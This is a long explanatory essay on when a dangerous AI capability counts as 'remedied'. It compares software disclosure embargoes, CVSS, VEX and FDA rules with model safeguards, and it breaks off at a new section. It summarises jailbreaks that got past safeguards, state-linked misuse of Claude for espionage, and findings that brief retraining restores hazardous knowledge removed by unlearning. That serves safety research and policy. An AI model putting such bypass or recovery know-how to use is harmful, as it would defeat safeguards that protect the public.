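# What counts as remediation for a dangerous capability that cannot be removed from a model

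## Software flaws, model capabilities and the purpose of an embargo

Remediation of a dangerous AI capability means whatever the people concerned accept as resolving a report that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computers or helping to build a weapon. The term comes from computer security. A software company usually remedies a flaw in its program with a patch, an update that corrects the faulty code, and whoever found the flaw keeps the details private until the patch is out. AI developers and outside testers have adopted much of this routine, including the period of silence, which is called an embargo. They have had less success finding an equivalent of the patch. A dangerous skill usually stays in the model, and developers work around it by filtering certain answers, limiting who may use the model, postponing its release, or repairing the systems that an attacker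 would target. Some developers and researchers also try to train the skill away.

Whether any of this deserves the name of a remedy depends on what a patch achieves for software.

### A flaw in Firefox

The software routine is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, wrote the standard handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The guide treats disclosure as a way to reduce attackers' advantage while someone repairs the flaw.

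A case from early 2026 went through every stage. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the web browser Firefox. After twenty minutes the model had found a memory error in the part of the browser that runs code sent by websites, which could let an attacker overwrite data with malicious content. One researcher reproduced the error on a separate machine and two colleagues confirmed it. According to Anthropic, the team then filed a report with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and attached a proposed patch. Mozilla's engineers checked the findings and had fixes ready before the next version shipped, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. That version, Firefox 148, came out on 24 February 2026. Mozilla had meanwhile asked for more reports and received over 100. It fixed 22 security flaws that the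 AI had flagged, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla publishes the details last, keeping its reports on security bugs closed until most users have the update, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026).

The patch removed the cause, which was the faulty code. Mozilla could check this because the reports came with tests that reproduced the faults, and a test that triggers a fault in Firefox 147 should run harmlessly in Firefox 148. The fix reached the people at risk through browser updates. It also made the details much less useful to attackers, since a description of a flaw in Firefox 147 is of little use once hardly anybody runs that version.

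Few patches go this smoothly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629, about one in eight, and warned that users may not have installed them. Because users may be slow to install patches, finders often wait before publishing the details of a flaw. Under Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor has 90 days to produce a patch, and the security firm publishes the details 30 days after the patch appears. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same 30-day wait.

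An embargo is an agreement not to discuss a flaw publicly until a later time. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* give its purpose as holding back disclosure while defenders prepare, and CERT/CC's conditions follow from that purpose. An embargo must have an exact end date and should last from a few days to a few months. Nobody may use it to delay publication indefinitely, whether by extending it repeatedly or by choosing a distant end date. When it ends, the parties may publish but do not have to. If the flaw becomes public early, the embargo no longer applies, and CERT/CC recommends that everyone immediately share whatever advice they have. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract with penalties, an embargo is something parties can leave, though doing so somewhat harms their reputation.

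All of these rules are based on the assumption that each week a flaw is kept secret brings the patch closer or puts it on more machines, until knowing about the flaw is much less useful.

### Why a model has no faulty line

A conventional program is text that people wrote, and a fault in it can be very small. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 27 years OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, contained networking code that checked the end of a range of data but not the start. Together with a second mistake, this let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network. A programmer can locate the fault and add the missing check.

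A language model has no such place. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that together determine what text it produces in reply to a given text. A program sets these weights automatically during training. It feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over an enormous body of text teaches the model grammar, chemistry, programming and much else, all stored in the same weights. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings to shape its behavior, including by teaching it to refuse certain requests.

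Models acquire hacking skill in the same way as their other capabilities. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and they add that the same gains made it better at patching. This seems plausible, since fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it and understanding how it works.

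Carlini and colleagues gave the models flaws that Firefox 148 had already fixed and measured how often they could write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla's patch fixed those flaws for good, but it could not reduce models' skill at exploiting future flaws, and that skill grew sharply within a couple of months.

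Useful and dangerous knowledge also overlap in the case of weapons, though the overlap is harder to measure. A model that can help a student understand how a pathogen infects cells has learned some of what a weapon maker would want to know. How well further training could remove the dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest is an empirical question. Nobody can answer it by searching the weights for a mistake, because the model is doing what its training rewarded.

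Software security has faced unpatchable problems before, so software flaws and model capabilities differ partly in degree. CERT/CC once issued a notice about classifiers trained by the weight-shifting procedure described above. These programs, which sort images or other data into categories, are all vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels them. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the inventors of the procedure had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that relied on it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes that researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw. It grants that ordinary software also has a few long-lived, unpatchable flaws. Institutions have been slow to adjust.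 *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) surveyed AI vendors' policies and found that 82% had no disclosure policy specific to AI. It also asked how a data scientist is supposed to "patch" a vulnerability. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, likewise finds that existing disclosure systems lack precedents for many machine-learning cases.

A developer who cannot correct the weights can still control the model's output. Most users of the leading models never handle the weights. Under deployment behind an interface, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the user sends a request through a website or another program, and the developer's system returns an answer. This gives the developer several places to put safeguards, which are measures in or around a model meant to stop misuse. They include refusal training, output classifiers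 (separate AI systems that monitor requests and responses and block those they classify as dangerous), monitoring, and account bans. Interface deployment has one advantage over a software patch, because a change on the server reaches every user at once, with nothing to install. Developers of open-weight models give up that control because they publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* states the consequence in its headline.

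"What the model can do" therefore has two meanings. The underlying capability is what the model can do with its safeguards switched off and with good prompting or tuning. The accessible capability is what a given class of user can get from the deployed system, safeguards included. In April 2026 the accessible capability of Mythos Preview varied widely between users, although the underlying capability was the same. According to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*, about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure could use it through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for repairing important software. The general public had no access. Safeguards can create a similar difference between two products. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* describes Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026,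 as a version of its Mythos model with added safety measures.

### Capability, jailbreak and harm

A report that a model is dangerous may concern its underlying capability, a way around its safeguards, or damage somebody has already done with it. People confuse these, but "fixed" means something different for each.

Suppose an evaluator switches off a model's safeguards and finds that it can write exploits. Strictly speaking, only removal would fix this, meaning a change that leaves the model unable to write exploits even when someone tries hard to elicit them. Anything that makes harm less likely or less severe but leaves the skill in place is a mitigation. Removal is harder to check than a patch. Mozilla can rerun a test for one known fault, but an evaluator who fails to elicit an exploit from a model has shown only that those particular attempts failed.

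A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across most of a dangerous domain. A jailbreak only brings out knowledge already in the weights, so jailbreaking a model that knew nothing dangerous would do little damage. Bypasses are not rare. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive, as Gliha and Freeman reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites research by one of its two writers that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it covered, using combinations of simple, public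 techniques.

Of the three, the jailbreak comes closest to a software flaw. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy. A jailbreak fits that definition, but a capability violates no policy by existing. A jailbreak can also have something like a patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of one. Google disagrees, holding that such problems need long-term effort across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if they are right, the fix changes the safeguards, so it reduces the accessible capability but leaves the underlying one intact. Another jailbreak could make it accessible again, and their own count suggests that more will be found.

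A dangerous capability causes harm only when someone uses it for a harmful purpose against a vulnerable target. Anthropic found that a group it suspected was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, succeeding in a small number of cases. Westword reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. These were sensible responses to the incident and ended that campaign, but they left Claude just as capable of the work the spies had wanted it to do.

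Arguments about a model become confused when people don't distinguish a bypass of its safeguards from the capability itself. When the US government suspended Fable 5, officials complained of a jailbreak, and over 100 security experts and executives answered that other models could find software flaws too, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. These claims could both be true, because the officials were talking about the bypass and the experts about the capability.

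### Withholding the details, withholding the model

In AI, the word "embargo" covers two practices. An embargo on information withholds the details of a finding: the wording of a jailbreak, the dangerous text a model produced, or the flaws it found in other people's software. An embargo on the model withholds the model itself from everyone or most people, by the developer's choice or on a government's order.

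An embargo on a model and an embargo on information about software flaws can exist separately, but the announcement of Mythos Preview combined them. Anthropic described the model's abilities in a 244-page model card, the first it had published without putting the model on sale, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes. The model stayed under embargo largely because of its skill at writing exploits, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Most of the flaws it had found were under an ordinary disclosure embargo, since maintainers had yet to patch over 99% of them. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a text that reveal nothing of its content but let anyone verify later that the text has not changed. Anthropic later allowed its partners to share findings outside the programme,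 as The Next Web reported in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. This loosened the embargo on information but did not by itself give anyone new access to the model.

Embargoes on models became more common in the autumn of 2026. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. An end date that the developer can move would not fit well with CERT/CC's rules,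 but those rules protect people who already run flawed software and need to know about the flaws. A public that does not yet have a model is in a different position. Defenders have the best claim to early access, because they could use the model to find flaws in their own software before somebody else does.

Delaying public disclosure of a capability can give defenders time to prepare, even though no patch for the model is coming. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearinghouse through which developers would tell government agencies and other companies early about capabilities that could be used for attack or defence. A related proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that without such notice, threats may arrive before defenders have had time to prepare countermeasures. Defenders then repair the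 systems under threat, and the model stays as capable as before.

This makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. If only removal counted as a fix, most embargoes on dangerous capabilities would never end, becoming the open-ended secrecy that CERT/CC rules out. Something close to that already exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's reward programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. If any new filter counted, a developer could declare a problem fixed while the model could still do everything that had caused the alarm. Two questions therefore need answers: which measures short of removal may end an embargo on the details or on the model, and what anyone may then truthfully say about a capability that is still in the weights.

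## How security and safety standards define a remedy

Software vendors and medical device makers dealt with partly fixed flaws long before language models existed. Their standards and regulations define when a flaw counts as remedied, but differ on whether measures that leave the flaw in place qualify.

### Remediation, mitigation and workaround

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC 29147, their standard on vulnerability disclosure, in 2018. Its European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), defines remediation as a "change made to a product or service to remove or mitigate a vulnerability". Under this definition, a vendor can remediate a flaw by deleting the faulty code or by changing a setting to make the code harder to reach. A note to the definition lists "patch" and "fix" as other words for remediation, and "workarounds" and "countermeasures" as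 other words for mitigations.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), a companion standard numbered 30111, covers the vendor's internal work and uses the same definitions. It recommends safeguards against premature disclosure of vulnerabilities "before they are fixed". If "fixed" means remediated, and remediation includes mitigation, then a vendor could call a mitigated flaw fixed and publish the details, although the phrase by itself seems to call for secrecy until the flaw is removed. The drafters probably had patches in mind, but their definitions don't require one. They may tighten the wording, since ISO has marked for revision ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), the international text that the European edition reproduces.

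CERT/CC is stricter. Its guide describes a fix as the way to remediate a vulnerability, and mitigation instructions as an "interim solution" for when the vendor can't produce a fix in time. These instructions may be as simple as telling users to switch off the affected feature. According to the guide, a full fix is preferable in nearly all cases, and mitigation advice "should at best be treated as a temporary solution". Elsewhere, CERT/CC is more flexible, describing a remediation plan as "ideally a software patch, but could also be other mechanisms". Still, its advice on mitigation assumes that a fix will follow. If nobody can remove a capability from a model, no fix will follow and the mitigation becomes permanent.

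ISO/IEC defines a vulnerability as "functional behaviour" of a product or service that violates a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to help people write exploits, and the chatbot helps anyway. The service's behaviour violates the policy, so an output classifier that blocked every such answer would remove the vulnerability in ISO's sense without changing the model's weights. The underlying capability is not a vulnerability under this definition or CERT/CC's, so the developer would have nothing further to remediate.

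That reading suits the developer's customers, who only use the service. It doesn't help anyone worried that a thief will copy the weights or that an employee will use the model without the filters. Two people can apply the same definition to the same model and disagree about whether the developer has fixed it if one is judging the service and the other the weights.

### How CVSS scored a partial fix

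The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the American non-profit FIRST, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 had three groups of metrics: base metrics for properties of a flaw that stay constant, temporal metrics for properties that change over time, and environmental metrics for a particular user's circumstances. One temporal metric, Remediation Level, recorded what kind of fix existed.

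An analyst calculated the temporal score by multiplying the base score by three factors, for the maturity of any exploit code, the Remediation Level and confidence in the report, then rounding the result up to one decimal place. Any factor left undefined counted as 1. With only the Remediation Level defined, a flaw with a base score of 9.8 was scored as follows:

| Remediation Level | Multiplier | Before rounding | Temporal score |
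|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 1.00 | 9.800 | 9.8 |
| Workaround | 0.97 | 9.506 | 9.6 |
| Temporary fix | 0.96 | 9.408 | 9.5 |
| Official fix | 0.95 | 9.310 | 9.4 |

Even a complete official patch took only 0.4 off the score and left the flaw in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0. This makes sense because a patch protects nobody until it is installed, and people mostly use the score to decide how urgently to install it. The multipliers are not estimates of how well each kind of fix works, and FIRST never claimed that a workaround leaves 97% of the danger in place.

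The labels also have narrower meanings than their names suggest. CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* defines a workaround as an "unofficial, non-vendor solution", while a workaround that the vendor issues counts as a temporary fix. By analogy, an output classifier from the model's developer would be a temporary fix, and a filter that a customer added would be a workaround. "Unavailable" covers both a missing solution and one that is "impossible to apply". The second case fits an open-weight model fairly well, because its developer can publish a safer version but can't make people who downloaded the old one switch.

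FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists Remediation Level among its retired metrics, and INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also records the removal. Many published scores had already left the metric out. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), for example, supplies base scores and a calculator that lets users add temporal data, such as Remediation Level, and environmental data themselves.

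Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* still gives credit for mitigations, but now does so through the environmental metrics. These were kept from the previous version and let users adjust a score for protections in their own systems. For instance, an organisation that runs a vulnerable program with fewer privileges can lower the score for its own machines, but not for anyone else's. This is also a more sensible way to treat a safeguard on a model, because a classifier on the public service does nothing to stop a tester or thief who has the same model without it.

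### "Not affected" by a flaw that is still there

Programmers build most software from shared components, so a flaw in one popular component raises an alarm about thousands of products. Many of those products are not in danger, for example because they never run the faulty part. Vendors needed a way to tell customers this without writing to each of them, which led to the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a machine-readable statement of whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. The standards body OASIS includes a profile for these statements in its Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format for security advisories.

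A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses: "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". "Fixed" means that the product version contains a fix for the flaw. A vendor that chooses "not affected" has to explain why, and the format offers five standard reasons:

- The product does not contain the component.
- It contains the component without the vulnerable code.
- It never runs the vulnerable code.
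- An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code.
- Inline mitigations already exist, meaning that protections built into the product prevent an attacker from using the flaw.

The label for inline mitigations is the closest these standards come to a label for a blocked capability. A vendor can use it to acknowledge that the vulnerable code is present while telling customers that they don't need to do anything. A developer with a good output classifier might want to make the same claim about a dangerous skill, that the model still has it but nobody can extract it.

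CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explained the five reasons in 2022 and set a high bar for this one. Attackers must be unable to subvert the protection, users must be unable to switch it off, and it must completely prevent exploitation by the known routes. A classifier on the developer's own servers can meet the condition about users, because they have no access to its controls. It fails the condition about attackers once somebody has a working universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's count of such jailbreaks suggests that this is common, so the accurate status for most models would be "affected", with a mitigation.

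A "not affected" statement covers only known routes to the faulty code, so a software vendor may have to revise it if someone discovers a new one. The label would be short-lived for a chatbot, because people look for new routes every day and need no special equipment. The status also applies to a product rather than to the weights inside it. A public chatbot with a classifier could qualify as "not affected" while a version for vetted researchers, with the same weights and no classifier, was "affected".

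CSAF has a separate remediation field for affected products. Its categories include a vendor fix, a mitigation, a workaround, no available remedy and no planned fix. In CSAF, a mitigation reduces the risk without resolving the vulnerability, while a workaround is a configuration that avoids exposure to it. ISO/IEC treats the two words as synonyms, and CVSS 3.1 reserved "workaround" for solutions from outside the vendor. A developer who announces a "workaround" for a dangerous capability has therefore told the reader very little. The developer would be blunter and more informative if it listed a mitigation and stated that it planned no fix, especially for a capability it wants to keep for legitimate users.

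### Medical devices and acceptable risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that hospitals often can't switch off. Its 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, defines remediation as any action that reduces the risk of patient harm from a flaw to an acceptable level. The manufacturer may remove the flaw completely or rely on compensating controls, which are protections outside the device's design that users can put in place.

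An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, might have a flaw in its network software. The hospital could move the pump to an isolated network. An intruder on that network could still exploit the flaw, but someone on the open internet could not. If the remaining risk to patients was low enough, the FDA would regard the flaw as remediated. Under CERT/CC's approach, it would not be remediated until the software was fixed.

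Under FDA guidance, manufacturers should assess how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt, and use both to judge whether the risk is "controlled" or "uncontrolled". Uncontrolled risk calls for further action. If a manufacturer warns its customers but gives them no way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the FDA considers the remediation incomplete.

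The FDA also recognised that nobody has good statistics on how often attackers will target a given device. It suggested that manufacturers assess exploitability instead, with a tool such as CVSS. The resulting score measures how hard an attack would be more than how likely it is. Difficulty doesn't determine likelihood, because few people want to tamper with an infusion pump even when it is easy, while many will put effort into a hard attack on a bank. AI developers, who have begun to write their own rules for accepting risk, face the same problem.

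Of the standards discussed here, the FDA's guidance gives developers the strongest precedent for calling safeguards a remedy. It was written for products whose withdrawal could itself hurt people, and a developer could argue that the same is true of a model that helps programmers and doctors. But the FDA asks whether the remaining risk is low enough, so a developer would need to show more than that a classifier has reduced it.

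### Stricter treatment of incomplete fixes

CISA set a stricter rule in November 2021 with a directive on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. It keeps a catalogue of these flaws and requires civilian federal agencies to deal with each one by a deadline. CISA adds a flaw only if agencies have a clear action to take, usually installing the vendor's update. If no update is possible, an agency has to take the product off its networks. For some flaws, though, CISA accepts a vendor's mitigation and tells agencies to stop using the product if none exists.

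Disconnecting a product is a thorough but drastic remedy. CERT/CC recalls that in 2004 it caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser, and asks how the public would react to similar advice about a phone, a car or a bank. For an AI model, disconnecting also leaves part of the problem unsolved. An agency that unplugs a vulnerable mail server is safe from attacks on that server, but if it stops using a chatbot, a stranger can still use the same chatbot to attack it. Withdrawing the model for everyone would help more, although the developer would still have the weights.

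Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, focuses more on the quality of the vendor's patch than on what users do. In its review of flaws that attackers exploited in 2020, the team called a patch complete only if it was both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch prevents all exploitation of the flaw, and a comprehensive one fixes the same mistake everywhere it occurs. Of the 24 exploited flaws the team counted, six were closely related to previously disclosed flaws whose patches had blocked one way to reach the mistake but left another open.

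The team's disclosure policy penalises this. Since 2020, when Project Zero finds that a fix is incomplete, it adds the new details to the original report, which may already be public, and gives the vendor no new deadline. Under such a rule, a developer that blocked only the exact wording of a jailbreak would get no extra time to fix a paraphrase that still worked. CERT/CC similarly advises vendors to look for other paths to a flaw before they settle on a fix, because a report often describes only one.

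The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more accommodating of mitigations, at least in its reporting rules. Article 14 requires manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. The 14-day period can therefore start with either a mitigation or a patch, whether or not anyone has installed it.

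In the final report, the manufacturer tells the authorities what happened and what it has done about it. The Act separately obliges manufacturers to remediate vulnerabilities without delay, including through security updates, so the reporting requirement should not be read as official approval for stopping at mitigation. Other rules and agreements determine when the public may see the details.

### Removal, acceptable risk and available measures

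These standards imply at least three tests of a remedy: whether the flaw is gone, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether the people exposed have a measure they can use. The Firefox patches from early 2026 did well on all three once users had updated, so nobody had to choose among them. The isolated infusion pump still has its flaw, but the remaining risk is acceptable. A patch that no one has installed meets the third test, though the risk may be just as high as before.

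Project Zero's idea of a complete patch and CERT/CC's preference for a full fix are both based on the removal test. The test assumes that the vendor can separate the flaw from what users want from the product. This is normally true of a missing check in a line of code, but it may not be true of skill at exploiting software, which overlaps with skill at patching it. The test also assumes that somebody can verify the removal, which is hard when the only evidence is failed attempts to elicit the skill. Even if the developer removes the skill from a new model, older copies elsewhere keep it.

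A blocked capability has the best chance of passing the FDA's test of acceptable residual risk, which avoids these difficulties. The test requires an estimate of the risk that will hold for a reasonable time. The maker of an infusion pump knows what the device does and can work out the worst that a faulty dose would do to a patient. A model's developer has to consider attackers it has never heard of and targets that have no connection with its product. One new jailbreak could suddenly invalidate the estimate without any change to the model. Someone also has to decide what risk is acceptable. A patient accepts some risk from a pump in return for treatment, but the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or had any say in its release.

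Article 14's timing and the old Remediation Level both depend on whether a measure is available. This is a reasonable test for ordinary software, because the owner of a vulnerable machine is both the person in danger and the person who can install the patch. With AI models, these are usually different people. The developer of a hosted model can add a classifier on its servers without the people in danger having to do anything, but those people can't check or improve the classifier. With an open-weight model, the person who would have to install the safer version may be the one planning the attack.

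How people can protect themselves depends on the threat. A company worried about AI-assisted hacking can patch the flaws a model has already found, but not the ones it will find later. Most people have no equivalent of a patch to protect them from a biological weapon.

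## Removing the capability from the model's weights

If a developer could delete a dangerous skill from a model, the people at risk would not have to patch anything themselves, and nobody would have to rely on a classifier. Researchers have tried two approaches. Unlearning retrains a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. The other approach changes the original training so that the model never acquires the knowledge, or stores it in a part that developers can remove afterwards. The training-time methods have held up much better in tests, but only unlearning can be used on a model that someone has already reported.

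### Scrambling the activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version described in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) has 3,668. Publishing real weapons questions would have been dangerous, so the specialists who wrote the test asked about related knowledge, such as general techniques for modifying viruses. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. A model scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for the more sensitive ones.

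The method is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, a layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and the next layer takes those numbers as its input. RMU adjusts the weights so that the activations at one layer become useless when the text is hazardous and stay as they were when it is harmless. It does this by minimising the sum of two penalties:

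forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖A − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over harmless tokens of ‖A − A₀‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here A is the activations of the model being modified, and A₀ is those of an untouched copy. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c scales it. Minimising the forget loss moves the activations on hazardous text towards an arbitrary and unusually large vector, which later layers cannot process well. The retain loss grows as the activations on harmless text move away from those of the original model, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The hazardous text came from biology papers and hacking-related GitHub documents, and the harmless text came from Wikipedia.

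An earlier version of RMU steered the model's activations towards those of a novice. The team dropped this idea after finding that the direction of steering didn't matter and that the method worked by enlarging the activations. RMU therefore works more by disrupting the model's internal processing than by making the model resemble a novice.

Li and colleagues tried it on three open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, measures general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%.

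| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP hacking | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while general knowledge scores fell by one or two points. Probes, which are simple programs trained to read the right answer directly from the model's activations, did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. The search used only one biology question and one hacking question, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

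The averages also hid sharp drops on the exam's virology and computer security questions, even though the exam covers these subjects at an introductory level. In a side experiment, the team made Zephyr-7B unlearn international and professional law, and its score in jurisprudence, a subject they wanted it to retain, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They did not try to make models unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss.

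### What brief retraining brings back

A low score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is still in the weights but something stops the model from using it. Li and colleagues raised the second possibility themselves, noting that RMU changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". To check, they made the model Mistral-7B unlearn hacking and then trained it further on hacking text. Its score recovered. They considered this outside the scope of their claims, because a company that keeps its weights private can run the unlearning as the last step before deploying the model.

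*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The unlearned Zephyr-7B scored 31%. A model that had lost its biology knowledge but could still spot such patterns might well have scored higher, so RMU may have stopped Zephyr from processing biology questions at all. This would also fit the gibberish.

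Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on a larger scale in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They kept eight versions from each method, trained to different degrees, and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover this knowledge in 11 ways. Five used only the prompt, and the other six altered the model's activations or weights, several of them through brief retraining.

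Each method received an unlearning score, where 1 is perfect. The score is the number of points a model lost on the WMDP biology questions minus the number it lost on tests of general ability, all divided by the largest possible loss on the WMDP questions. The original Llama scored 70% on those questions and guessing would score 25%, so the largest possible loss was 45 points. With a method called representation rerouting, the model lost 44 points on the WMDP questions and about one point of general ability, which gives a score of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

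The table shows WMDP biology scores, in percent, for the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

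Representation rerouting seemed to remove the capability almost completely, but retraining the model restored nearly all of it. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood most of the retraining, and it severely damaged the model's fluency, cutting a conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12.

The retraining was brief, needing at most 16 steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, and at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 examples raised the biology score by over 25 points. It is much more likely that the retraining restored access to knowledge the model still had than that 64 examples taught it that much biology.

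Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached the same view in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a literature review with no new experiments. They argue that unlearning by retraining typically masks a capability and leaves the patterns that produce it largely intact. They cite work in which models regained unlearned knowledge after training on small amounts of harmless, unrelated text. A company could therefore undo the unlearning by accident just by training such a model on its own documents.

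Their review also raises a practical problem with using unlearning as a patch. Each round tends to make the model lose some useful ability, and the next round starts from the damaged version, so the losses add up. Mozilla can fix a hundred flaws in a row and end up with a better browser, but a developer that answered every new report with another round of unlearning would slowly ruin its product.

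For a hosted model, unlearning can still be a worthwhile mitigation. A jailbreak that gets past refusal training may produce only gibberish on the dangerous subject. If independent testers confirmed this, and customers had no way to retrain the model, the developer would have a decent case for publishing the jailbreak. The same evidence doesn't support releasing the weights of an embargoed model, because unlearning only suppresses the capability, and anyone who downloaded the weights could restore it in 16 training steps.

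Short retraining is also a useful test for models that nobody outside the company will retrain. In experiments by Che and colleagues, it recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks in 64 of 65 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied more prompt attacks, which most of the team had not seen, and retraining matched or beat those in 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use the result as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract. But all 65 models descended from one Llama model, and others may behave differently.

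### Leaving the material out

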